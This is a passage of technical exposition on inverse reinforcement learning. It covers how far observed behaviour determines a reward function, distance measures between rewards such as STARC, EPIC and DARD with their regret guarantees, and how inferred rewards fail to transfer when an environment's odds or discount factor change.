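Such a rule gives a definite answer, but much of that answer comes from the rule rather than from the agent's behavior. Suppose rewards must lie between −12 and 12, and the observer maximizes w + 0.9m − x. The inferred rewards are then −12 for taking, 12 for waiting and 12 for collecting, while the true rewards are 10, 0 and 12. The observer would conclude that the agent strongly likes waiting and strongly dislikes taking the reward of 10, although the agent only preferred a slightly larger sum.

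### Agents that break ties

Skalse and colleagues' characterization of optimal behavior is sharper than Ng and Russell's because it also assumes that the agent takes every optimal action with positive probability. The actions the agent takes in a state must then be equally good, and any action it never takes there must be strictly worse. The policy therefore determines the set of optimal actions in every state, and hence the reward up to optimality-preserving transformations. This rules out the zero reward unless the agent takes every available action in every state.

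Many optimal agents would not behave like this. If two actions are equally good, an agent may always choose the same one. An observer who allows for this can't tell whether an action the agent avoids is worse or equally good. Strict inequalities then weaken to Ng and Russell's "at least as good", and the zero reward becomes a candidate again.

The rewards also no longer divide into separate groups. The zero reward is consistent with an agent that always takes and with an agent that always waits, so it would belong to two groups. Skalse and colleagues say that their framework does not describe this case well.

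Wrongly making the stronger assumption does little damage if the aim is only to find an optimal policy. Suppose taking and waiting are equally good and the agent always waits. The observer wrongly concludes that taking is worse, but a machine that optimizes the inferred reward will also wait, which is still optimal. The error matters more if the aim is to learn how the agent values taking.

Skalse and colleagues' second assumption is that the policy depends on the reward only through the set of optimal actions. Without this assumption, an agent could choose between two equally good actions with a probability whose decimal digits encode its entire reward function, and an observer who knew the code could recover that function from the policy.

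### States the agent never visits

So far we have assumed that the observer knows the whole policy, including what the agent would do in states it never visits. Real data consist of trajectories, which show the policy only in the states the agent visits.

For noisy agents this makes little difference. Boltzmann-rational and MCE agents take every action with positive probability, so they eventually reach every reachable state. Cao and colleagues note that if the agent can get from any state to any other, the policy and the transition probabilities can be estimated by counting from a single, sufficiently long record. The only additional ambiguity is that transitions the agent can never reach can have any reward.

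An optimal agent may avoid large parts of its environment. Suppose the agent at S has a third option, opening a door to a room, but always waits instead. The room could contain a reward of 1,000,000, as long as the penalty for opening the door is large enough that waiting is still better. With γ = 0.9 and waiting worth 10.8, any penalty above about 900,000 is enough. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in general, rewards in unvisited states are essentially unconstrained, but the rewards for leaving the visited states may have to compensate for them so that leaving never becomes attractive.

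A machine that optimizes any of these rewards from the same starting state will stay on the agent's path. But if a fault puts it in the room, its behavior there depends on a part of the reward that the observer had no evidence about.

### Continuous states and actions

The theorems above assume finitely many states and actions, which excludes a robot arm whose position can take any value in a range. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the MCE result to very general state and action spaces. It considers tasks with a fixed number of steps, no discounting, and bounded rewards that depend on state, action and time.

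In this setting, two rewards produce the same distribution of trajectories if and only if they differ by potential shaping, apart from changes to the rewards of state-action pairs that the agent encounters with probability zero. The potential can vary from step to step but must be zero after the last one. The proof again compares log-probabilities. If these agree for two rewards, the difference between the two soft value functions is the required potential.

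The exception for events of probability zero corresponds to unreachable transitions in the finite case. It is larger here because a continuously distributed arm has zero probability of being at any one exact position, so a reward placed only on that position has no effect on behavior. Every MCE agent spreads its choices over all available actions, so the same events have probability zero whatever the reward is, and the observer can identify them without knowing the reward.

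Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also treat rewards that are weighted sums of known features, such as speed and distance from an obstacle, with unknown weights. They show that changing the weights leaves behavior unchanged exactly when the change lies in a direction along which the fitting objective has no curvature. These directions do not depend on the true weights, so an analyst can compute in advance which combinations of weights the data could ever determine.

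### Which uses tolerate the ambiguity

The table compares two kinds of evidence for five uses of an inferred reward. The comparison applies when the observer knows the whole policy and the environment stays the same.

| Use of the inferred reward | Noisy policy, known β or α | Optimal policy that takes every best action |
|---|---|---|
| Finding an optimal policy | Sufficient | Sufficient |
| Ranking all policies | Sufficient | Not sufficient |
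| Predicting a noisy agent with the same reward | Sufficient | Not sufficient |
| Finding the value of a state or an action | Not sufficient | Not sufficient |
| Choosing between outcomes that are left to chance | Not sufficient | Not sufficient |

Skalse and colleagues conclude that the ambiguity of most data sources doesn't matter to someone who only wants to compute an optimal policy and use it in the same environment. An algorithm that may not find an optimal policy needs the ranking in the second row, which an optimal agent's behavior does not provide.

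The third row includes predicting behavior under one noise model from behavior under the other. Boltzmann-rational and MCE policies have the same invariance partition, so an observer who has seen only a Boltzmann-rational agent can work out how an MCE agent with the same reward would behave.

Neither kind of policy is enough for the fourth row, and this can matter even in a simple decision. Suppose bringing somebody to S, where they can choose between taking and waiting, carries a penalty of 5 in the same units as the rewards. If their rewards are 10 for taking and 12 for waiting, being at S is worth 10.8 to an optimal agent, so the trip is worthwhile. If their rewards are 1 and 2, being at S is worth 1.8, so the trip is not worthwhile. The person behaves the same way at S in both cases, so watching them there cannot show whether they should have been brought.

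## Measuring how far an inferred reward is from the true one

An inferred reward will rarely match the true one exactly, even if we ignore differences that don't affect behavior. To judge whether the error is small, we need a distance between reward functions. The obvious choice is the L2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their entries.

The L2 distance is misleading because it can be large between rewards that rank policies identically and small between rewards that rank them in opposite orders. For example, multiplying the first reward for tea, coffee and water, (10, 9, 0), by 100 leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, yet the two rewards are about 1,332 apart. Dividing the first reward by 1,000 gives (0.01, 0.009, 0). This reward and its negative rank all policies in opposite orders, yet they are only about 0.027 apart.

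Another option is to train a policy on the inferred reward and score that policy with the true reward. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, point out that a low score may only mean that the training algorithm failed. A high score can also mislead, because a reward that is right only about the best option passes the test but may fail once that option becomes unreachable.

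### What a good distance must guarantee

A useful distance should track regret, which is the true reward lost by acting on the wrong reward function. Let R₁ be the true reward function, R₂ the inferred one, and J₁(π) the expected return of policy π under R₁. Suppose a machine replaces policy π₁ with a policy π₂ that scores at least as high under R₂. The regret is J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂), and it is most informative when divided by max J₁ − min J₁, the range from the worst policy to the best. The worst-case regret is the largest value of this ratio over all such replacements.

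For example, suppose somebody orders one drink a day. The true reward is 10 for tea, 9 for coffee and 0 for water, while the inferred reward is 10 for tea, 0 for coffee and 9 for water. A perfect optimizer always serves tea and causes no regret. But a policy that serves tea on 90 percent of days and coffee on the rest is worth 9.9 a day under the true reward and 9 under the inferred one. Serving water every day is also worth 9 under the inferred reward, so a machine could switch to that, although its true worth is 0. The worst-case regret is therefore 99 percent.

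Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, require two properties of a distance d. It is *sound* if it bounds worst-case regret from above. That means there is a positive constant U such that, whenever J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁),

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂)

It is *complete* if it also bounds worst-case regret from below. That means there is a positive constant L such that, for any two rewards, some pair of policies with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁) satisfies

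J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≥ L × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂)

Completeness also requires the distance between two rewards to be zero if all policies are equally good under each of them. The constants may depend on the environment but not on the rewards.

Soundness means that a small distance guarantees low regret. Soundness alone is easy to achieve. For example, setting the distance between any two different rewards to 1 would be sound, because regret can't exceed the full range of possible returns. Completeness rules out this distance, which would be useless because it treats harmless differences between rewards the same as disastrous ones.

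### Building the distance in three steps

STARC stands for Standardised Reward Comparison, and it is a family of distances with the same three steps. The first step removes potential shaping and successor redistribution with a linear map c. One such map is Value-Adjusted Levelling (VAL):

c(R)(s, a, s') = E[ R(s, a, S') − V^π(s) + γ V^π(S') ]

S' is the random next state, and π can be any policy, such as choosing at random, as long as it is the same for both rewards. The right side is the advantage A^π(s, a), which neither redistribution nor shaping changes. In the take-or-wait example with γ = 0.9 and a coin-flip policy, the rewards of 10 and 12 give −0.4 for taking and +0.4 for waiting, and so do the rewards of 1 and 2.

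The second step divides the result by its size under some norm, which removes positive scaling. If the first step leaves a reward that is zero everywhere, it stays at zero. The third step measures the distance between the two standardized rewards.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, use a version convenient for proofs. For each reward, they take the one with the smallest L2 norm among all rewards that differ from it by shaping and redistribution. Their distance is half the L2 distance between the standardized rewards.

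The daily drink example is simple enough to work out by hand. It has one state, and all three actions lead back to it. If π picks drinks at random, V^π is the average reward divided by 1 − γ, so −V^π + γ V^π is minus the average reward. VAL therefore subtracts the average reward from each drink's reward. With one state, this is also the smallest-norm choice, so both versions agree.

The true reward (10, 9, 0) has a mean of 6.33. Subtracting the mean gives (3.67, 2.67, −6.33), and dividing that by its L2 norm, 7.79, gives (0.47, 0.34, −0.81). The table shows the same calculation for four inferred rewards and compares each with the true one.

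| Inferred reward | Standardized | Half L2 distance | Worst-case regret | Regret of a perfect optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1000, 900, 0) | (0.47, 0.34, −0.81) | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| (10, 1, 0) | (0.81, −0.34, −0.47) | 0.42 | 80% | 0% |
| (10, 0, 9) | (0.47, −0.81, 0.34) | 0.82 | 99% | 0% |
| (−10, −9, 0) | (−0.47, −0.34, 0.81) | 1 | 100% | 100% |

The 80 percent in the second row comes from comparing coffee every day with a mix of tea on one day in ten and water on the rest. Both are worth 1 a day under the inferred reward, but under the true reward coffee is worth 9 a day and the mix is worth 1.

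The theorems guarantee that the constants U and L exist, but their size depends on the environment, so a distance of 0.42 does not mean a loss of 42 percent. The last column shows how strict the standard is, since a perfect optimizer would do no harm with three of the four rewards. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of regret is fairly strong and that a weaker one might allow a more permissive distance.

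### Distance as an angle

Expected return is a linear function of a policy's occupancy measure, the list of discounted visits to each transition. The occupancy measures of all policies together form a shape with flat sides, which in the daily drink example is a triangle with corners at tea, coffee and water. A reward function determines the direction across this shape in which expected return rises fastest. The first two steps of STARC keep only this direction.

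If two rewards point in almost the same direction, a policy change that raises expected return under one nearly always raises it under the other. As the angle between them grows, more policy changes can raise expected return under one and lower it under the other.

The proof of completeness constructs two policies to show this. The solid contains a small ball of the same dimension. One diameter of the ball is at right angles to the inferred reward and lies in the plane containing the directions of the inferred and true rewards. The policies at its two ends score equally under the inferred reward, so a machine may replace the one that is better under the true reward with the one that is worse. The true reward changes along the diameter in proportion to the sine of the angle between the two rewards. If that angle is more than 90 degrees, a diameter along the direction of the true reward gives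 an even larger loss.

The proof of soundness starts with two standardized rewards that differ by at most ε on every transition. Any policy's expected returns under the two rewards then differ by at most ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ). So if one policy is at least as good as another under one reward, it can be worse under the other reward by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). The rest of the proof converts this loss into a share of the true reward's range.

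Skalse and colleagues also prove that any two sound and complete distances, including all STARC distances, agree up to constant factors. Each of these distances is zero exactly when the two rewards order policies the same way.

In Skalse and Abate's version, the distance between two rewards at angle θ is sin(θ/2), because it is half the L2 distance between two vectors of length 1. Rewards that order policies identically are at distance 0, orthogonal rewards are at sin 45°, or about 0.71, and opposite rewards are at 1. A distance of 0.5 corresponds to 60 degrees, which is well short of orthogonal but still a large error. If the set of occupancy measures were a disc, that angle would allow a worst-case regret of 87 percent. A reward that makes all policies tie has no direction, and its distance from any reward that distinguishes between policies is also 0.5.

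### Two earlier distances

Gleave and colleagues proposed the first distance that compares rewards without training a policy, which they named Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). It also standardizes each reward before comparing:

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[ γ R(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − γ R(S, A, S') ]

Here the states S and S' and the action A are drawn independently, so the formula does not depend on which transitions are possible. The formula removes the effect of potential shaping but not of successor redistribution. EPIC then removes the effect of scaling by taking the correlation ρ between the two standardized rewards over a chosen set of transitions, and defines the distance as √((1 − ρ)/2).

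This design suits a machine that may end up in an unfamiliar environment. In one test, a simulated point had to get around a wall to reach a goal. Two learned rewards with EPIC distances of 0.04 and 0.07 from the true reward produced near-expert policies, while two others with distances of 0.57 and 0.78 produced poor ones. The same pattern held after the experimenters moved the wall.

The measured distance depends on which transitions are compared. Gleave and colleagues built a reward that was correct except near one location, the "mirage", where it was higher than at the true goal. Its distance from the true reward was almost zero when measured on an expert's path, which never went near the mirage. It rose to 0.40 on a mixture of expert and random movement, a better indication of the poor policy this reward produced.

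EPIC has a regret bound for optimal policies: the regret is at most the EPIC distance times a constant times the L2 norm of the true reward. This bound can be loose, because successor redistribution can make the norm very large without changing anything the agent can influence.

Suppose an agent chooses between a sure 0 and a gamble that leads to A or B with equal probability. The true reward is 1,001 for A and −999 for B, so the gamble is worth 1 on average. The inferred reward is 999 for A and −1,001 for B, so the gamble is worth −1. The two rewards rank the options in opposite orders, and the worst-case regret is 100 percent. But the rewards for individual outcomes are almost perfectly correlated, so the EPIC distance is small. A STARC distance averages over A and B first, which leaves two opposite rewards. Skalse and colleagues use this kind of construction to prove that EPIC is not sound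 in any environment.

EPIC is not complete either. Suppose one reward function is nonzero only for one action in one state, where it gives 1 for one outcome and 0.1 for another, and a second reward function swaps these two values. Both favor policies that take this action more often, whatever the probabilities of the outcomes, but the EPIC distance between them is positive.

EPIC also has a practical problem, which Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) identified in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*. It evaluates rewards on impossible transitions, such as a home robot teleporting across a room. A learned reward is likely to be arbitrary on these transitions because none occurred in training. Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) keeps the four terms of EPIC's formula but draws next states from a model of the environment.

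In a simulated robot arm, the EPIC distance from the true reward was slightly smaller for a reward learned from preferences (0.165) than for one learned from labels (0.182), using transitions from random actions. This order was wrong, because the policy trained on the preference reward had a return of 33 and the one trained on the label reward had 82. The DARD distances were in the right order, at 0.064 for preferences and 0.050 for labels. Wulfe and colleagues warn that DARD becomes sensitive to noise where neighboring transitions all have similar rewards, as in robots that move in tiny time steps.

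DARD still does not remove redistribution, and Wulfe and colleagues give no regret bound for it. Its last term can also involve impossible transitions. Skalse and colleagues describe an environment that cycles through three states whatever the agent does. All policies are equally good there, but the DARD distance can be positive between two rewards that differ only on transitions that never happen.

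### How well the distances predict regret

Skalse and colleagues tested 223 ways of measuring distance on 49,152 pairs of rewards. They generated random environments with 32 states, 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.95. To obtain pairs at smaller distances, they also moved step by step from one random reward to another, because two random rewards are nearly always close to orthogonal. For each pair, they found the best policy for each reward and scored it by the other reward. They then divided each loss by the range of possible returns and averaged the two results.

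The table gives the correlation between distance and regret for several combinations. The L1 norm adds up absolute values instead of squares. The weighted version multiplies each entry by the probability of the transition, so impossible transitions have no effect.

| What the first step removes | L2 norm | L1 norm | Weighted L1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.618 | 0.597 | 0.598 |
| Shaping, by EPIC's formula | 0.778 | 0.814 | 0.830 |
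| Shaping, by DARD's formula | 0.782 | 0.824 | 0.835 |
| Shaping and redistribution, by VAL | 0.856 | 0.873 | 0.873 |

VAL did best in every column. It was also less sensitive to the choice of norm. One combination reduced EPIC's correlation to 0.052, while VAL's never fell below 0.70 as long as the second step was included. Without that step, no version of VAL exceeded 0.18.

The advantage over EPIC shrinks from 0.078 to 0.043 when EPIC's formula is combined with the weighted norm, so part of the advantage seems to come from knowing which transitions are possible. The highest correlation, 0.876, came from a variant of VAL that removes only shaping but uses a weighted norm in the third step. The experiment measured the regret of optimal policies, whereas the theorems concern the worst case over all policies, so it supports STARC as a practical predictor but does not test the guarantee.

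Skalse and colleagues ran a second experiment on a simulated arm with continuous positions, where they had to estimate the distances from samples. They used the full L2 distance, which runs from 0 to 2.

| Reward compared with the true one | Expected | Estimated |
|---|---|---|
| True reward with shaping | 0 | 0.90 |
| True reward plus a second, lesser target | Small | 1.26 |
| Random reward | About 1.41 | 1.38 |
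| Negative of the true reward | 2 | 1.71 |

The estimated distances are in the right order, but their values are inaccurate. A reward that orders policies exactly as the true reward does should be at distance zero, yet its estimated distance is more than 50 degrees. Skalse and colleagues attribute this to sampling noise, which can only add to a sum of absolute differences. Estimates this inaccurate can be used to rank candidate rewards, but not to certify that one is safe to optimize.

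Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, object to the amount of computation STARC requires. VAL needs a value function, which in a large environment means training a neural network to approximate it, although Skalse and colleagues describe their distances as easy to compute. Nyanhongo and colleagues argue that training this network partly defeats the purpose of comparing rewards without training a policy.

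A shortage of data affects both EPIC and DARD. A 10-by-10 grid has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions between cells, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. The Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance adds further averages to EPIC's formula so that missing transitions distort it less. In tests that included StarCraft II and hospital records, it worked better than the earlier distances for telling whether two inferred rewards came from the same agent.

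Measuring error with any of these distances requires knowing the true reward. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 survey, recommends them for data sets that include the true reward. An observer trying to learn what a person wants has no such data, so for that observer the distances are mainly useful in theorems about how large the error could be.

### One environment and one discount factor

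A STARC distance is computed for a particular transition function and discount factor, and its guarantee holds only for those. Gleave and colleagues give a reason such a restriction is unavoidable. If the next state is random whatever the agent does, all policies are equally good and regret is always zero, however different the rewards are. A distance that ignores the environment therefore cannot give a lower bound on regret that holds in every environment.

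Skalse and colleagues suggest computing the distance with the transition function of the environment where the machine will operate. This works if somebody knows that environment or can sample from it. The distance can be small in the original environment but large in the new one, and it can also change with the discount factor. In the take-or-wait example with γ = 0.9, the rewards of 10 and 12 are at distance 0 from the rewards of 1 and 2. With γ = 0.8, taking is better under the first pair, but waiting is still better under the second (1.6 against 1). The distance between the two pairs is then 1, the largest possible.

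## Using an inferred reward in a changed environment

Observers often infer a reward in one environment to use it in another. For example, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether a reward learned from one car's demonstrations in one city could train a different car in a different city. Successor redistribution preserves behavior only for particular transition probabilities, and potential shaping only for a particular discount factor. If the transition probabilities or the discount factor change, rewards that fitted the old behavior equally well can lead to different choices.

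### When the odds change

In the earlier example of an even gamble between A and B, one reward function assigns them 4 and 0, and the other assigns them −96 and 100. Both average 2, so an agent with either one prefers the gamble to a sure reward of 1.

If the probability of A rises to 60 percent, the gamble is worth 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 under the first reward and 0.6 × (−96) + 0.4 × 100 = −17.6 under the second. A machine that optimizes the first reward then gambles, while one that optimizes the second takes the payment.

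The loss from using the wrong reward depends on which reward is true. If the person's rewards are 4 and 0, a machine that uses −96 and 100 takes the payment, which is worth 1.4 less to the person than the gamble is on average. If the person's rewards are −96 and 100, a machine that uses 4 and 0 gambles, which leaves the person 18.6 worse off on average than the payment would have. A much smaller change in the probability of A is enough to make the two rewards favor different choices, because under −96 and 100 the gamble becomes worse than the payment once that probability passes about 50.5 percent.

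### When the discount factor changes

Potential shaping does not change which policies are optimal, whatever the environment's transition probabilities, because its terms cancel along every trajectory. But they cancel only if returns are computed with the same discount factor as in the shaping formula.

In the take-or-wait example with γ = 0.9, rewards of 10 for taking, 0.9c for waiting and 12 − c at M fit the agent's behavior whatever the potential c of M. Suppose a machine then plans with γ = 0.8. Its return from waiting is

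0.9c + 0.8 × (12 − c) = 9.6 + 0.1c

With the true reward, c = 0, waiting is worth 9.6 and the machine takes the 10. With c = 5, the rewards are 4.5 for waiting and 7 at M, and waiting is worth 10.1, so the machine waits. (An observer who assumes the wrong discount factor for the agent makes a different error, which a later section covers.)

The extra 0.1c is an instance of a general formula in Skalse and Abate's proofs. If shaping uses the discount factor γ₁ but the machine plans with γ₂, every arrival at a state s adds (γ₁ − γ₂) Φ(s) to the return, discounted as usual, apart from a constant that is the same for all policies. A machine that can influence how often it visits s then has an incentive to seek out or avoid s that is unrelated to what the person wants.

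### Why no change is small enough

Skalse and Abate prove that such reversals are possible after any change to the transition function, even for one action in one state. Their result applies to any behavior model that gives the same policy for any two rewards that differ by redistribution. Every model based on action values does this, including the three standard ones. Some of the rewards that fit the observed policy are then almost opposite in the new environment, with a STARC distance as close as one likes to 1, the largest possible value.

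The same holds for shaping and any change of discount factor, unless the environment is trivial, meaning that in every state, all actions lead to the same probabilities for the next state. The daily choice between tea, coffee and water is trivial in this sense, because today's drink does not affect tomorrow's options. Discounting can't affect which drink is best, since the agent never has to choose between a small reward now and a larger one later.

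These results hold for every true reward. Whatever policy the observer sees, the rewards that fit it include nearly opposite pairs. If two rewards are opposite, at least one is 90 degrees or more from the true reward, which is a STARC distance of at least 0.71, unless the true reward makes all policies tie. In the old environment, every reward that fits a noisy policy is at distance zero from the true reward.

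The proof for redistribution comes down to two equations for each action whose odds have changed. In the gamble, let A and B stand for the rewards of the two outcomes, and let r be any number:

0.5A + 0.5B = 2

0.6A + 0.4B = r

The first equation keeps the old behavior unchanged, and the second sets the gamble's value at the new odds to r. The solution is A = 5r − 8 and B = 12 − 5r, so r = 2.4 gives A = 4 and B = 0, and r = −17.6 gives A = −96 and B = 100. Two different probability distributions always produce independent equations, so a solution exists for every r. The observer's data therefore do not limit what the gamble could be worth at the new odds.

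To reach a distance near 1, Skalse and Abate choose a reward R† that has no effect on behavior in the old environment but distinguishes between policies in the new one. If R is the true reward, then R + αR† fits the old behavior for every number α. When α is large and positive, R† almost entirely determines how the sum ranks policies in the new environment. When α is large and negative, that ranking is nearly reversed. This works for any true reward R.

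### A slippery grid

To illustrate the redistribution result, Skalse and Abate describe a square grid whose edges wrap around, so that an agent that moves up from the top row reappears at the bottom. In the old environment the floor is slippery, so an agent that tries to move right is equally likely to land directly to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right. The other three directions work the same way. In the new environment, every move goes where the agent intends.

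The table shows two rewards of the kind they describe, which depend only on where the agent lands relative to where it was.

| Where the agent lands | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Directly right | 1 | −1 |
| Up-right or down-right | 1 | 2 |
| Directly up or down | 0 | 0 |
| Directly left | −1 | 1 |
| Up-left or down-left | −1 | −2 |

On the slippery floor, trying to move right is worth 1 on average under both rewards, since (−1 + 2 + 2) / 3 = 1. Trying to move left is worth −1, and trying to move up or down is worth 0. On the new floor, moving right is worth 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second. An agent that kept trying to move right on the slippery floor may have liked moving right, or it may have disliked moving right but liked the diagonal slips.

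None of these numbers is large, but the change of floor is drastic. If the new floor is only slightly less slippery, so that the chance of going straight rises by one percentage point to 34.3 percent, moving right is still worth 0.97 under the second reward. A reversal then requires much larger rewards, such as −67 for landing directly right and 35 for each diagonal, with the opposite values on the left.

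### How large the misleading rewards must be

The discount example shows the same pattern. For several new discount factors, the table gives the potential c beyond which the inferred reward leads to the wrong choice, and the rewards at that value of c. In every case, the old discount factor is 0.9 and taking gives 10.

| New γ | Right choice | Wrong choice when | Reward for waiting | Reward at M |
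|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Take | c > 4 | 3.6 | 8 |
| 0.85 | Wait | c < −4 | −3.6 | 16 |
| 0.88 | Wait | c < −28 | −25.2 | 40 |
| 0.89 | Wait | c < −68 | −61.2 | 80 |
| 0.899 | Wait | c < −788 | −709.2 | 800 |

At γ = 0.89, the observer goes wrong only if it infers that the agent loses more than 61.2 by waiting and receives more than 80 afterward. At γ = 0.899, both amounts must be about ten times as large. They almost cancel, leaving the gap of 0.8 that the observer saw. The theorems hold for arbitrarily small changes because they place no limit on the size of rewards. If the observer knew that no reward exceeds 80, changing γ from 0.9 to 0.89 could not reverse the choice in this example.

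Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a positive result of this kind for changed transition probabilities. They assume that the agent's objective includes a term that favors randomness, as in the MCE model, and that rewards depend on state and action and come from a bounded set. Under these assumptions, a reward learned from a single expert remains nearly as good as the true one if the transition function changes little enough. This doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate, whose proof requires α to grow without limit.

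Choosing a candidate with small rewards therefore protects against small changes, but not larger ones. Suppose the observer knows that taking gives 10 and picks the fitting candidate with the smallest sum of squares. That candidate has c = 6.6, with rewards of about 6.0 for waiting and 5.4 at M, and is smaller than the true reward. At γ = 0.89 it leads to the right choice. At γ = 0.8 it makes waiting worth 10.3, so the machine waits when it should take.

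Error in the theorems is also relative to the gap between the best and worst possible returns. At γ = 0.8, waiting instead of taking loses 0.4 out of a possible 10, which few people would consider serious, but the worst-case regret is 100 percent because the two returns are only 0.4 apart.

An inferred reward can be arbitrarily wrong for a transition that was impossible in the original environment, because the observed behavior did not depend on that transition's reward. Suppose waiting now fails 1 percent of the time, and the agent then stops with nothing. If the observer assigned this failure a reward below −69.2, waiting looks worse than taking.

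### Rewards that depend only on state and action

Redistribution is impossible if the reward depends only on the state and the action, so the first theorem does not apply to such rewards. Many IRL methods assume rewards of this form. This assumption seems harmless, because one can replace the rewards for an action's possible outcomes with their average.

Skalse and Abate explain that a reward that depends on an action's outcome can be replaced by its average over the possible outcomes, but the two are equivalent only for one transition function. If a person's reward for a gamble is 4 for outcome A and 0 for outcome B, the average at even odds is 2. If the odds change to 60:40 in favor of A, the true average becomes 2.4, but the replacement reward for gambling is still 2. Assuming that the reward doesn't depend on the outcome therefore helps only if that is true of the person's actual reward.

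Even then, shaping remains, in a form that averages the potential over the old transition probabilities:

R₂(s, a) = R₁(s, a) + γ E[Φ(s')] − Φ(s)

This change is harmless at the old odds but not at new ones. Suppose the agent receives its reward one step after the gamble, for whatever it does at A or B, and then stops. Let γ = 0.9. With rewards of 10 at A and 0 at B, the gamble is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 at even odds. Potentials of 10 for A and −10 for B swap the two rewards. Because these potentials average zero at even odds, they add no reward to the gamble itself, and it is still worth 4.5. If the probability of A rises to 60 percent, the gamble is worth 5.4 under the original rewards and 3.6 under the swapped ones. A machine offered a sure 4 instead would therefore gamble under the original rewards and refuse under the swapped ones. When the reward comes one step after the agent lands on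 A or B, the ambiguity is due to shaping rather than redistribution, but the observer still can't tell which outcome the person prefers.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour cite their earlier proof that an observer must know a state-action reward up to a constant for it to transfer exactly to every transition function in some neighborhood, however small. Observing one noisy expert leaves the reward undetermined in as many dimensions as there are states, and only one of those dimensions is the harmless constant.

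They also give an example in which the true reward depends only on the state and is 1 in one of two states and 0 in the other. In one of the environments the observer sees, actions don't affect where the agent goes next, so the agent chooses at random and the negative of the true reward fits its behavior just as well. In a new environment, the agent can stay in the rewarding state or leave it. A machine that optimizes the negative of the true reward there loses about 4.81. By comparison, a reward of 1 at every step would be worth 10 in total.

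### Where the conditions hold

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) describes which changes of environment matter for MCE agents whose rewards are bounded and are weighted sums of known features. Demonstrations in one environment determine some combinations of the weights and leave others open. The reward transfers well if the best policy in the new environment depends mainly on the determined combinations. The paper proposes choosing further environments in which to observe the expert, which the next section discusses.

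Robotics often involves changed environments, since an object's mass or friction affects where it ends up after a push. A local guarantee is more likely to cover a small change in friction, because engineers can often put sensible limits on the rewards. A switch to a different robot may be too large a change for it to cover.

A machine acting on a person's behalf will usually face different odds from the person, even in the same room. Suppose somebody never carries four glasses at once, either because they hate breaking glasses or because they find a full tray tiring. If the observer knows only how often this person drops things, both explanations can fit equally well. A robot that never drops anything should carry four glasses in the first case, but perhaps not in the second if the reward for carrying them is still negative. The discount factor is likely to differ too, because researchers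 in reinforcement learning typically choose it somewhat arbitrarily, as Skalse and Abate point out.

Large rewards that almost cancel are also harder to dismiss for human preferences. A driver may accept a one-in-a-million chance of a crash that they value at −1,000,000, which lowers the expected reward of a trip by 1. An observer could explain the same behavior by a dislike of driving worth −1 per trip. On an icy road where a crash is ten times as likely, the expected loss from crashes rises to 10, but a machine that inferred a dislike of driving would still subtract only 1 from the trip's reward.

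## Data and assumptions that narrow the possible rewards

Watching the same driver on dry and icy roads could show whether they fear crashes or dislike driving. If a crash is ten times as likely on ice, a driver who fears crashes should make fewer trips when roads are icy, while one who only dislikes driving has no reason to change. Observers without such data can restrict the form of the reward, ask people to compare outcomes, or adopt a rule for choosing among the remaining candidates.

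### Two discount factors

Suppose the agent at S is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, and the observer knows that taking gives 10. With γ = 0.9, rewards of 0.9c for waiting and 12 − c at M fit the agent's behavior for every c. The observer can determine c by also watching the agent when γ = 0.8, because waiting is then worth 9.6 + 0.1c. The agent waits 40 percent of the time, which means waiting is worth 0.4 less than taking, so c must be 0. If c were 5, the agent would wait 52 percent of the time.

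An observer who doesn't know the reward for taking can still learn a lot. Let x be the reward for taking, w for waiting and m for collecting at M:

w + 0.9m − x = 0.8

w + 0.8m − x = −0.4

Subtracting gives 0.1m = 1.2, so m = 12, and the reward for taking is 10 higher than the reward for waiting. The two rewards could be 10 and 0, or 0 and −10. The agent passes through S once and must either take or wait there, so adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change its choices.

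Cao and colleagues proved a general version for MCE agents whose reward depends on the state and the action. If two agents share a reward, the formula that converts a policy into a reward gives two expressions for it:

α log π₁(a | s) + V₁(s) − γ₁ E₁[V₁(s')] = α log π₂(a | s) + V₂(s) − γ₂ E₂[V₂(s')]

The two environments may differ in their transition functions as well as their discount factors, so E₁ and E₂ denote separate averages over next states. The observer knows both policies, which leaves |S| × |A| linear equations in 2|S| unknown values. In a task that never ends, adding a constant to every reward does not change either policy, so the observer can at best find the reward up to a constant.

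Rolland and colleagues turned this into a computable test. For each action a, let P₁ₐ and P₂ₐ be the transition matrices of the two environments. Placing I − γ₁P₁ₐ and I − γ₂P₂ₐ side by side for each action, then stacking the resulting blocks vertically, gives a single matrix. The observer can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if the rank of this matrix (its number of linearly independent columns) is 2|S| − 1.

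When only the discount factor differs, the condition has a simpler form. Constants must be the only functions of the state whose expected next value is the same for every action in every state. To see why, suppose that a change to the reward is potential shaping at both discount factors, with potentials Φ₁ and Φ₂. Then

E[ γ₁ Φ₁(s') − γ₂ Φ₂(s') ] = Φ₁(s) − Φ₂(s)

The right side does not involve the action, so under the condition γ₁Φ₁ − γ₂Φ₂ must be constant, and Φ₁ − Φ₂ equals the same constant. Since γ₁ and γ₂ differ, both potentials are constant too, and the change only adds a constant to the reward.

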